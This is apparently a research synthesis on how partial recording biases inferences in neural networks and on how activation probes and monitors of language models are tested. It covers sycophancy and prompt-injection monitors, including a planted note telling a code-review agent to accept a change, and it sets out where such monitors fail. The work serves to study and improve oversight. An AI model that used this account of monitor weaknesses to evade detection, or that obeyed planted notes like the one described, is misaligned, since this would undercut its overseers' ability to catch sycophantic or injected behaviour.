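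An analyst who regresses $y$ on $x$ will find that $y$ is 0.5 higher on average when $x$ is 1 higher. This is a good prediction as long as nobody interferes with the network, because a high $x$ usually means a high $z$. But $x$ doesn't appear in the equation for $y$, so if someone adds 1 to $x$, $y$ stays the same.

More data doesn't remove this bias, because the estimated slope converges to 0.5 while the true effect is zero. The standard error is about $\sqrt{0.75/n}$, so it falls from 0.09 with 100 examples to 0.0009 with a million.

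Recording $z$ solves the problem. Subtracting $z$ from both units leaves $a$ and $b$, which are unrelated, so a regression of $y$ on both $x$ and $z$ gives $x$ a coefficient of 0 and $z$ a coefficient of 1.

An imperfect copy of $z$ removes only part of the error. If the analyst records $z$ plus independent noise of variance $s^2$, the coefficient of $x$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{2 + 1/s^2}.$$

When the noise has the same variance as $z$, this is 0.33, and when it has a tenth of that variance, this is 0.08. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is also an imperfect copy, so an analyst who controls for it may still find a link that doesn't exist.

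Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they infer connections between neurons from recorded activity. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, explain that common methods compare neurons in pairs, so unrecorded neurons can make recorded ones appear connected when they are not.

### Two mechanisms that look the same

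An analyst who records only some of a network's units can also misunderstand how the whole network works. Neuroscientists often train an artificial network to reproduce recorded brain activity, then examine that network instead of the brain. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this method on a simulated "teacher" network instead of a brain, so that they could check the results against a known mechanism. They trained a "student" model to imitate the part of the teacher's activity that they recorded.

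The teachers were recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another over time. Both had the task of adding up an input signal and remembering the total, but they did this in different ways:

- In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to stay constant. The network can hold any total along this pattern, like a dial that stays where someone leaves it.
- In a feedforward chain, each stage passes the signal to the next. No stage holds it for long, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end of the chain.

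The two mechanisms differ in their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a pattern of activity re-excites itself. If a single unit forgets its input over a time $\tau$, a pattern with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ below 1 fades over

$$\frac{\tau}{1 - \lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.99 therefore makes a pattern last 100 times as long as a single unit's memory. The line attractor has one eigenvalue of 1, while the chain's eigenvalues are all 0.

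Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each teacher's neurons and fitted a student with five internal dimensions. Both students reproduced the recorded activity very well and looked like line attractors, although the chain teacher was not one. In each student, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, and earlier researchers had taken a ratio above 2 as a sign of a line attractor.

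A chain's memory lasts roughly as long as its number of stages times $\tau$, so a chain of five stages can't hold activity as long as a chain of hundreds. A small network can only produce slow activity by having a pattern excite itself, so the small student had to do this to fit the data.

A simpler version, a very long chain of units driven only by random noise, shows that this is again a hidden common cause. Suppose the analyst records only the last few units. The first recorded unit gets its input from an unrecorded neighbour. After so many stages the signal changes very slowly, so the two units have almost the same activity. The student does not include the neighbour, so the fit attributes the neighbour's input to the recorded unit itself. As the chain gets longer, the strength of this false self-connection approaches 1.

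The method is sometimes right. When the teacher was a line attractor, the student recovered it from 5% of the neurons. Qian and colleagues also proved that, for a class of networks that includes all those with symmetric connections, partial recording can't make the slowest pattern look slower than it is. An analyst who finds a line attractor therefore can't tell from the fit alone whether it is real.

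They also tested nonlinear teachers with four fitting methods, and all four inferred the wrong dynamics. Some students settled into repeating cycles that the teacher didn't have. Adding units to the student to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem. The reliable check is to disturb the activity and see whether it recovers as the model predicts.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to give the model a list of the connections that can exist. In a simulated zebrafish, a model without this list missed most of the connections from one group of neurons to another and accounted for the second group's activity with false feedback within that group. A model with the list, but not the connections' strengths, recovered which connections were positive or negative and roughly how strong they were.

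### Biased estimates of collective properties

Some properties belong to a network as a whole, such as how far activity spreads through it. One measure of this is the branching parameter $m$, the average number of spikes that one spike triggers in the next time step. If $m$ is 0.99, one extra spike leads to an average total of $1/(1-m) = 100$ spikes, including itself. At $m = 1$, the activity may never die out.

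The usual estimate of $m$ is the slope when the analyst regresses the activity at each time step on the activity one step earlier. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, tested this estimate on a simulated network of 10,000 units with a true $m$ of 0.99:

| Units recorded | Estimated $m$ | Implied total spikes per extra spike |
|---|---|---|
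| 100 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

When a recording covers only a small sample of neurons, a network close to instability looks like one whose neurons fire almost independently. The number of spikes in the sample depends heavily on which neurons happen to fire. This varies by chance from one step to the next, which weakens the correlation between steps. A longer recording measures the weakened correlation more precisely but doesn't remove the bias.

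In this case there is a correction. Wilting and Priesemann showed that the luck weakens the slope by the same factor $B$ whatever the gap between the two measurements. For a gap of $k$ steps, the slope is

$$r_k = B\,m^k.$$

With 100 recorded units, $r_1$ is 0.37 and $r_2$ is about 0.366. Their ratio is $m$, 0.99, although neither value equals $m$ itself. Fitting the decay over many gaps therefore recovers $m$ without knowing $B$ or the size of the network. In recordings of 50 neurons from a cat's visual cortex, the usual method estimated $m$ as 0.271, while the corrected method estimated it as 0.984.

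The correction works only if recorded activity is, on average, proportional to total activity, and if activity spreads roughly as the model assumes. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of process produced the data can't derive such a correction.

A second measure may also fail to reveal the bias. The Fano factor divides the variance of spike counts by their mean, and it equals 1 when spikes occur independently at a constant rate. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) shows that the Fano factor approaches 1 or falls below 1 when the sample is very small, whatever the true value of $m$. An analyst could therefore get the same wrong answer from both measures and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

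Which units are recorded matters as well as how many. Levina and colleagues illustrate this with avalanches, bursts of activity that spread from unit to unit, in a simulated grid. Recording randomly chosen units roughly preserved the distribution of avalanche sizes. Recording all $N$ units in a small window produced false peaks at $N$ and its multiples, because an avalanche that swept through the window activated every unit in it.

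Partial recording does not affect the properties of a single recorded unit, such as a neuron's firing rate, as the preprint of *Subsampling scaling* (2017) points out. Errors arise when the analyst uses the recorded units to draw conclusions about the rest.

### Quiet cells

Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, about a hundred neurons should be close enough for a single electrode to detect, but researchers generally report fewer than ten. In the past, researchers often moved the electrode until they found a very active cell, which made the sample even less representative.

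Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, argue that most of the neurons thought to be silent in the cortex do fire, but slowly. Some neuroscientists had concluded that over 90% of cortical neurons might be silent. Levenstein and Okun cite recordings made with a fine glass pipette placed next to each cell, a method that can also detect silent cells. Of 106 neurons recorded this way in one area of the mouse cortex, only 14 fired less than once every 100 seconds.

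In the same pipette recordings, the slower-firing half of the neurons produced 4.1% of the spikes. In data from modern silicon probes, the slower half produced 8.7%, which suggests that these probes still miss some quiet cells, although the two datasets came from different brain areas. If a probe detected only the faster half of the neurons in the pipette data, the average firing rate would appear almost twice as high as it is.

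Silent neurons are much more common elsewhere in the brain. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 pipette recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, in rats exploring their surroundings. Of these, 163 were from silent neurons. A correction that is right for one area could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Missing quiet neurons can also distort the inferred wiring. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* notes that most studies of connections between neurons rely on active neurons and largely exclude quiet ones. A neuron that is quiet during the experiment may still matter in situations the experiment didn't include.

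Switching to another recording method can replace one bias with another. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch et al., 2021) compared electrodes with calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow, in the same areas of the mouse visual cortex. More neurons responded to images in the electrode recordings, but the responding neurons appeared more selective in the imaging data. The images that neurons responded to most strongly were largely the same with both methods. Electrodes were more likely to pick up highly active cells, while imaging exaggerated rapid bursts of spikes and missed some isolated spikes. An analyst using only one method would have had no reason to suspect either error.

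### When a few units are enough

A small sample can work very well if many units reflect the same few signals. In the example with $z$, suppose that the analyst still can't record $z$ but can record $n$ other units that it drives, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and leaves a close copy of $z$. If the analyst controls for this average, the false coefficient of $x$ falls to

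$$\frac{1}{2 + n}.$$

This is 0.08 with 10 extra units and 0.01 with 100. These values are the same for a network of a thousand units or a billion, as long as the recorded units are typical.

Brain activity often has this structure. During many tasks, the activity of hundreds of neurons mostly varies along a few directions, so a few numbers are enough to describe it. Levina and colleagues present a result by Gao and colleagues on how many neurons an experiment needs to capture the shape of this activity. The required number is proportional to

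$$\frac{\prod_k L_k}{\prod_k \lambda_k}$$

where $L_k$ is the range of each task variable and $\lambda_k$ is how far that variable can change before the activity looks substantially different. Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction for one second. If its brain activity changes substantially every 0.1 seconds and every 90 degrees, the ratio is $10 \times 4 = 40$. The number of neurons in the brain area has little effect, since the distortion from sampling grows only with its logarithm. An experiment with a few hundred neurons may therefore describe a simple task well, even though it misses almost the entire brain.

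The result assumes that the unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to the recorded ones and that many neurons take part in the activity. If only five neurons in a million carry a signal, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them.

The activity of the recorded units must also differ between the network's possible states. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had to discard the channels near an electrical stimulus. Two states that produce different patterns across the full set of channels may look identical on the remaining ones. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* shows that activity reconstructed from a very small sample can vary widely depending on which neurons are in the sample, even when the analyst knows the network's equations.

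Even under good conditions, a small sample may reveal what a network is doing but not how. The feedforward chain that Qian and colleagues studied also had low-dimensional activity, and their student network reproduced that activity accurately but used the wrong mechanism. Similarly, *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) notes that a model trained on the current and voltage of a simulated nerve cell may recover the cell's hidden state without finding the right mechanism.

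#### Combining many partial recordings

An analyst who cannot record every unit at once can record different units at different times. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, tested this on two small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. One had four hidden layers of 128 units each, and the other had seven, the widest with 512 units.

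In each recording, they kept all ten outputs and a random subset of the units in one hidden layer. They usually made ten recordings, each with a new subset and different images. To combine the recordings, they filled every gap with the missing unit's average value, then trained another network to predict the outputs from the completed data.

With about 20% of the units in each recording, the predictions were nearly as good as with the whole layer, and wider layers needed a smaller share. A single small subset wasn't enough, but using many could largely make up for this, even when the total number of recorded values stayed about the same. Filling the gaps with averages worked better than a more sophisticated method that estimated the missing values from the recorded ones.

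Ten random subsets, each containing 20% of the layer's units, together cover about 89% of the units, but only about a third of all pairs of units ever appear in the same recording. For the other two-thirds, the analyst can't directly measure whether the two units vary together.

Redundancy probably explains much of the success. If several units carry similar information, the recorded ones can substitute for the unrecorded ones. This helps predict the outputs, which is what Arani and colleagues meant by reverse engineering. But redundancy also makes the mechanism harder to identify, as the redundant neurons did in the simulated two-bit memory.

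The digit task is also easy, and the networks were tiny. When Arani and colleagues predicted a monkey's hand movements from up to 172 neurons in its brain, adding neurons kept improving the predictions, with no sign of levelling off.

### What carries over to artificial networks

An analyst with access to an artificial network can avoid many of these problems. A hook reads a unit that outputs zero as easily as a very active one. The analyst can also replay the same input and record anything missed the first time, including $z$. This isn't possible when the operator has access only to a sidecar model.

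The analyst also knows the weights, which neuroscientists rarely do. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* shows that researchers who knew how the neurons were connected could predict unrecorded activity well above chance from a few recorded neurons, while predictions made without the connections failed. The number of recordings they needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the number of neurons in the network. In an artificial network, replay is simpler than prediction, but the result suggests that an analyst should use the weights instead of inferring connections from activity alone.

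A transformer's design rules out many false links. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't affect each other at the same token position. If their outputs are correlated there, something earlier must be the cause.

In a standard transformer, earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream. If an analyst records the whole stream before layer 20, at the current token position and all earlier ones, no unrecorded activation from layers 1 to 19 can have a separate effect on the later layers. For the hypothetical 40-layer model, this recording takes up 10 KB per token. If the analyst instead recorded the same number of units scattered across all layers, earlier layers could still affect later ones through many unrecorded activations.

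An analyst who fits a model to activations can still infer a false mechanism. Suppose the analyst records a few coordinates of the stream entering layer 20 and predicts their values at each token from those at the previous token. If the text stays on one topic, the values will change slowly, and the fit will probably show strong self-connections, like those that Qian and colleagues found. But while a transformer processes a prompt, the stream entering layer 20 at one position can't affect the stream entering layer 20 at the next. Information about the topic reaches both positions from lower layers. This follows from the architecture, though Qian and colleagues tested only recurrent networks.

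Even an analyst who records everything can't always tell a cause from something that accompanies it. Suppose $x$ is almost a copy of $z$, because $a$ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Even with both recorded in 10,000 examples, the standard error of $x$'s coefficient is about 1, so the analyst can't tell whether $x$ has no effect or a large one. In a language model, two features may be this hard to separate because they nearly always occur in the same texts. The analyst then needs texts in which only one occurs, or has to change one activation directly.

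Recording 5% or 20% of units may not be enough in a language model, even if it was enough in a neuroscience simulation. An analyst can measure the effect of partial recording by recording every unit for a small set of requests, repeating the analysis on random subsets of different sizes, and comparing the results. Arani and colleagues recommend this kind of test as standard practice in neuroscience, where results from a complete recording are usually unavailable. The subsets should also resemble the real monitor's selection. If the monitor records one complete layer, a test using units scattered across the network could miss the kind of error that appeared in the avalanche windows.

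## Testing whether a reading adds information and whether the model uses it

Suppose a probe detects, with an AUROC of 0.95, when a language model has changed its answer to agree with the user. Three possibilities still need separate tests. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies such changes, such as the position of the token it reads. It may detect the changes themselves, but only from information available in the text. And even if the activations reveal more than the text does, the model may not use the part that the probe reads.

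### Can the property be decoded?

A probe with enough capacity can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

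They call the gap between the accuracy on the real task and the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task. But the large MLP learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

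Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is missing, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" a single label, while in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a different kind of problem from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control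 score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

#### Shuffled labels

A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels and train the probe again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this to small sequence models. On a yes-or-no task, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%. If a probe does much better than chance on shuffled labels, the operator should look for a mistake, such as test examples that leaked into the training data.

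Shuffling all the labels can't reveal a shortcut, because it breaks every link between the inputs and the labels, including the shortcut. If most attacks in the data are in English and most harmless requests are in Finnish, a probe that detects only the language will do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just as a real attack detector would. The operator should instead shuffle the labels within each language. Each language then keeps its share of attacks, so a probe that relies on language alone will score as well as before.

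*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to token positions. The probes predicted whether each hidden state had a successful or failed outcome, and success rates varied by position, so a probe could score above chance by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels within each position and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the real probe's. The difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detected more than the position.

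### Does the internal state reveal more than the text?

If a classifier that reads only the text does as well as a probe, the operator doesn't need hooks, buffers or access to the model's internals. Training both on the same labels and comparing them can test this, but the probe may do better because it is a better classifier, not because it has better information.

#### The original computation against a rerun

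Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, avoided this problem by keeping the monitor's design the same and changing only the computation it reads. Their monitors had to predict whether a suggestion in the input had changed a model's answer. The researchers ran each case with and without the suggestion, and counted it as positive if the model gave the suggested answer only when the suggestion was present. They removed cases in which the model didn't follow the suggestion, so the monitor had to predict whether a model that gave the suggested answer would have done so without the suggestion.

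They used two tasks, and in both the model answered with a single token and no written reasoning:

- In the sycophancy task, someone describes a conflict from their life and the model judges whether that person was in the wrong. The suggestion is a remark by the user that gives an opinion on this.
- In the prompt-injection task, an AI agent retrieves a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it. The retrieved data contain a planted note, which claims that a human reviewer has approved the code and tells the agent to accept it.

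The monitor is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the monitored model. These weights switch on only after the interaction has ended, so they can't affect the answer. The monitor then receives a question, such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and reads the interaction from the frozen key-value cache. It can read every layer and token position, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right ones in advance.

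As a first check, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitors learned to distinguish the two kinds of run, although the text contained no clue.

They then trained one monitor on caches from the original interactions and three more on caches from altered versions:

- Paraphrased: another language model rewords the input. In the code task, the format of the retrieved data also changes.
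- Serialized: the wording stays the same, but the whole exchange appears inside one user message, with tags that mark who wrote what.
- System prompted: the exchange stays the same, but an instruction at the start explains that it is a replay of an earlier conversation.

All four monitors had to predict what the model had done in the original run. These are the AUROCs for sycophancy, averaged over five training runs:

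| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Same question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original computation gave the best result for every model, but its lead over the strongest altered context was at most 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B the 95% confidence interval for this lead includes zero. Small differences matter more near the top of the scale, however. For Qwen3-32B, which had the largest lead, the monitor misordered about 3% of positive–negative pairs with the original computation and about 4.4% with the strongest altered context, so the original computation produced about a third fewer errors.

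Changing the wording reduced performance much more, by 0.07 to 0.10. For this task, an operator who has to choose should probably keep the exact tokens rather than the activations.

The prompt-injection results cover only two models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly every code change. The AUROC was 0.94 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Gemma 4 12B with the original computation, compared with 0.93 and 0.79 with the best altered context.

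#### One number from the model's output

The logit margin in the table is a baseline that uses only the probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run:

$$m = \log p(\text{other answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

If the model gives the suggested answer 55% and the other answer 45%, $m$ is about −0.2. If it gives them 95% and 5%, $m$ is about −2.9. The suggestion is more likely to have changed the model's answer when the suggested answer leads by only a little.

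The margin, a single number, detected sycophancy better than a trained monitor that read the paraphrased version. On prompt injection, it was hardly better than guessing for Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.56. For Gemma 4 12B it reached 0.82, slightly above the monitor given the original computation, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The margin is worth trying first, but an operator can't assume it will work on a new task. It is also harder to define when the answer is a long text instead of one of two tokens.

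#### Cases that depend on the wording

Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at cases whose label changed when they reworded the input. The model had followed the suggestion in both versions, so the label changed because the model's answer without the suggestion depended on the wording. These cases made up about 17% of the sycophancy test cases for Qwen3-14B.

Every monitor did worse on these cases. The logit margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor with the original computation did best for all four models, often by more than on the full test set. The prompt-injection task showed a similar pattern. An average over mostly easy cases can therefore hide much of the benefit.

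The comparison with the paraphrased monitor isn't quite fair here, because these are by definition the cases where paraphrasing changes the label. The serialized and system-prompted versions keep the original wording, so they are better comparisons. An operator also can't identify these cases in live traffic without running the model several more times.

In a test on Qwen3-14B, each monitor read only the run without a suggestion and had to predict whether a given suggestion would change the answer. Again, the monitor that read the original run did better than those that read altered versions.

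#### Replayed and live caches

The "original" caches in these experiments were themselves replays. When Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors for Qwen3-14B on live caches instead, the monitors performed nearly identically.

This result is encouraging for training monitors offline, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers processed one request at a time in both runs and kept the software versions and numerical precision the same. A replay can differ more from the live run on a busy server, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison there.

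#### Monitors that read only text

The altered contexts don't show how well a text classifier would do, because the monitored model itself rereads the text in each one. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared probes with monitors that read only text. The task was again to predict whether a hint had changed a model's answer, but on mathematics problems and common-sense questions.

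The researchers used several versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One writes out its reasoning, one answers directly, and two reason in hidden vectors that never become text (latent reasoning). They trained all versions to follow hints more often so that there would be enough cases to detect. The text monitor is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and the probe reads the activations at the answer tokens.

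Each cell of this table gives the AUROC on the dataset the monitors were trained on, followed by the AUROC on a new dataset of the same kind. The first value is calculated from the average changes that Ferreira and colleagues report.

| Monitored model | Task | Text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | Mathematics | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Writes out its reasoning | Questions | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
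| Answers directly | Mathematics | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Answers directly | Questions | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | Mathematics | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | Questions | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

When the model wrote out its mathematics, the text monitor did as well as the probe. A model that follows a hint often contradicts its own work in the text. The tested model's answer disagreed with its last calculated step in 79% of the cases where it relied on the hint and in only 4% of the others.

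The reasoning on common-sense questions showed fewer signs of reliance on the hint, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. The reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. To test whether such mismatches matter, the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from another example chosen at random, and the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

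Ferreira and colleagues agree with Oldfield and colleagues that a monitor can often do well without the original activations, and that the activations help more when other signals are weak. But the two studies found very different benefits from the activations. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the version that answers directly is closest to Oldfield and colleagues' setup, and there the probe beat the text monitor by 0.23 on the common-sense questions. In Oldfield and colleagues' study, the lead over the best altered context was at most 0.014.

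Part of the explanation is probably that the monitor has to estimate what the model would have answered without the hint. A monitor that runs on the same model can use that model's tendencies, even when the format of the text has changed, while a separate text classifier has to learn them from examples. The two studies also differ in model size, tasks and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. If the explanation is right, an operator who can't record activations live could get most of the benefit by replaying the text through the same model, but much less by running a different model alongside the original.

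A probe can also fail badly on new data. In the last row of the table, the probe's AUROC on common-sense questions fell to 0.53, close to guessing and below the text monitor's.

#### Choosing a baseline that could win

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, show how much a probe's apparent value depends on the baseline. They built 155 families of four physics problems, where the problems in each family differ only in an irrelevant detail. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high when the floor area was 10 square metres as when it was 80.

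The researchers call a family sensitive if changing the detail can lower the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which means a drop in probability by a factor of about 1.65. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. A linear probe then had to predict this from the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything:

| Predictor | AUROC |
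|---|---|
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier on the spread of next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the answers to two versions | 0.668 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe looks clearly more useful than the text-based predictors, but only slightly better than the predictor in the second row, which uses just the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is.

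To compare the probe with the entropy baseline, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of families and scored both predictors on the same families each time. The probe scored 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.074 to 0.141. Its score was also the best from 28 layers, and the researchers did not correct for that selection. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the entropy baseline missed 64%. The probe's probabilities were slightly more accurate on average, but on this evidence an operator who already logs the entropy has little reason to add the probe.

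A probe's score on new data can also be misleadingly high. A probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 families that the researchers built after training it. These families were of two types, and the AUROC was only 0.667 within one type and 0.688 within the other. The probe gave high scores to one type, in which eight of ten families were sensitive, and low scores to the other, in which only two of five were. Much of the overall result therefore came from telling the types apart. All of these numbers are imprecise because there were so few families.

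The researchers also tested the probe on areas of physics it hadn't trained on. It reached 0.750, compared with an average of 0.734 after 1,000 shuffles of the labels, so they conclude that they haven't shown it works in new areas. But a complete shuffle of the sensitivity labels should give about 0.5. They may instead have shuffled which area each family belonged to. The result would then mean that a new area is no harder for the probe than a random group of families.

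### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can outperform every baseline and still read information that the model does not use, for example because of a hidden common cause. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses an activation.

The analyst can keep live monitoring passive by intervening only on an offline copy of the model, during a replay. The analyst should then compare the result with an unchanged replay on the same copy. If it were compared with the live run, small differences between the replay and the live run could be mistaken for effects of the intervention.

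If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the analyst can remove that component from an activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Or they can replace it with the component from another input, whose activation is $\tilde h$:

$$h' = h + (w \cdot \tilde h - w \cdot h)\,w$$

The copy then continues the forward pass from $h'$, and the analyst measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Removing a component sets it to zero, which may never occur in normal use, so the probability may change because the activation is unusual. Swapping the component at least replaces it with a value from a real input.

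If nothing changes after the removal, the model may still use the property. For example, if the model stores the same fact along two directions and later layers can read either, removing one has no effect. As the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* puts it, single-direction ablation (removal) "is not a necessity test". The analyst can train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still finds the property, the removal was incomplete.

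#### Predicting the new behaviour exactly

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* that "readable does not mean used". They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Each input contained the rules of a simple machine and a sequence of up to 32 symbols. Each symbol moved the machine to a new state, and the model had to report these states and the machine's outputs. The answer for the first symbol became readable after the first loop, the answer for the second after the second loop, and so on.

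To test whether the model uses the readable information, they took pairs of inputs that had the same rules and the same symbols after the eighth, but had led to different machine states by the eighth symbol. Just after the eighth loop, they copied the vector at position 8 from the first run into the second. If the model computes the later states from this vector, the second run should continue exactly like the first.

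According to a simulator run beforehand, the swap would change the later answers in 237 of 256 pairs. In all 237 pairs, and in each of ten models, every answer at the remaining 24 positions matched the simulator's. Copying a vector back into its own run changed nothing, so the copying itself didn't cause the changes. Matching answers computed in advance is much stronger evidence than a mere change in behaviour. But the swap replaced all 128 numbers in the vector, so the result doesn't show which part of it the model uses.

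A second experiment shows that a state can be readable before the model can use it. The researchers froze the vector at each position as soon as its answer became readable, while the other positions kept updating. In models that otherwise answered perfectly, accuracy at the last position fell to 4.1% with one training method and 6.3% with another. Waiting two more loops before freezing restored accuracy to 99.8% for the first method, and waiting four was enough for the second. The frozen vectors already held the correct answers, but later positions needed the updates that freezing prevented.

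These are small models on an artificial task, so the delay of two to four loops doesn't indicate how many layers a large language model would need. But it does mean an analyst shouldn't assume the model starts using information at the first layer where a probe can detect it.

#### Ruling out other effects of an intervention

Mishra and colleagues looked for the part of Qwen that makes it sensitive to irrelevant details. They switched off four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 strongly sensitive families and measured how much of the drop in log-probability disappeared:

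$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the drop. A recovery of 0 means no change, and 1 means the drop is gone. The average recovery was 1.87, so the intervention overcorrected, making the model more confident with the distracting value than with the original one. Capping each recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.97.

Almost any large disturbance might change the model's confidence, so they ran six controls:

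| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random changes of the same size in the same place | Recovery 0.02 |
| The same intervention in layer 10 | Recovery 0.37 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | Recovery −0.04 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | Recovery 0.41 |
| Activations from a stable family that also contains an irrelevant detail | Recovery 0.59 |
| Accuracy on 40 other families | 70.0% before, 71.3% after |

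The random changes had almost no effect, and the model's accuracy didn't fall, so general damage can't explain the result. Activations from the stable family, the most demanding control, produced about a third of the effect of the most important head, which suggests that part of that effect isn't specific to sensitivity.

The result also has a narrow scope. The researchers tested the intervention on ten further families that they hadn't used to choose the heads. It worked for all five with an irrelevant variable but for only one of the five that stated the same quantity in different units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval included zero (−3.5 to 6.7), and in a DeepSeek model there was almost no effect.

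The probe reads a direction in the residual stream, which switching off heads also doesn't test. The researchers tested this direction separately by adding it to the activations of 30 stable families. Even at twice the probe's normal scale, only 37% became sensitive. Copying whole activations from sensitive families into stable ones increased the drop by at least 0.3 in 86 of 100 pairs. The probe's direction therefore seems to carry only part of what makes the model sensitive.

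An operator can still use such a probe to raise alarms, because an alarm only has to predict the behaviour. The stronger test is necessary when someone claims the probe measures the cause, or expects to fix the behaviour by changing the activation the probe reads.

### Reporting a monitor

A monitor's accuracy can also fall when developers train the model against it or an adversary targets it, so a good result has a limited life. A useful report lets readers judge both the result and its age:

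1. Give the score of the best cheap baseline on the same examples, such as a text classifier, the logit margin or the entropy. Include a confidence interval for the difference.
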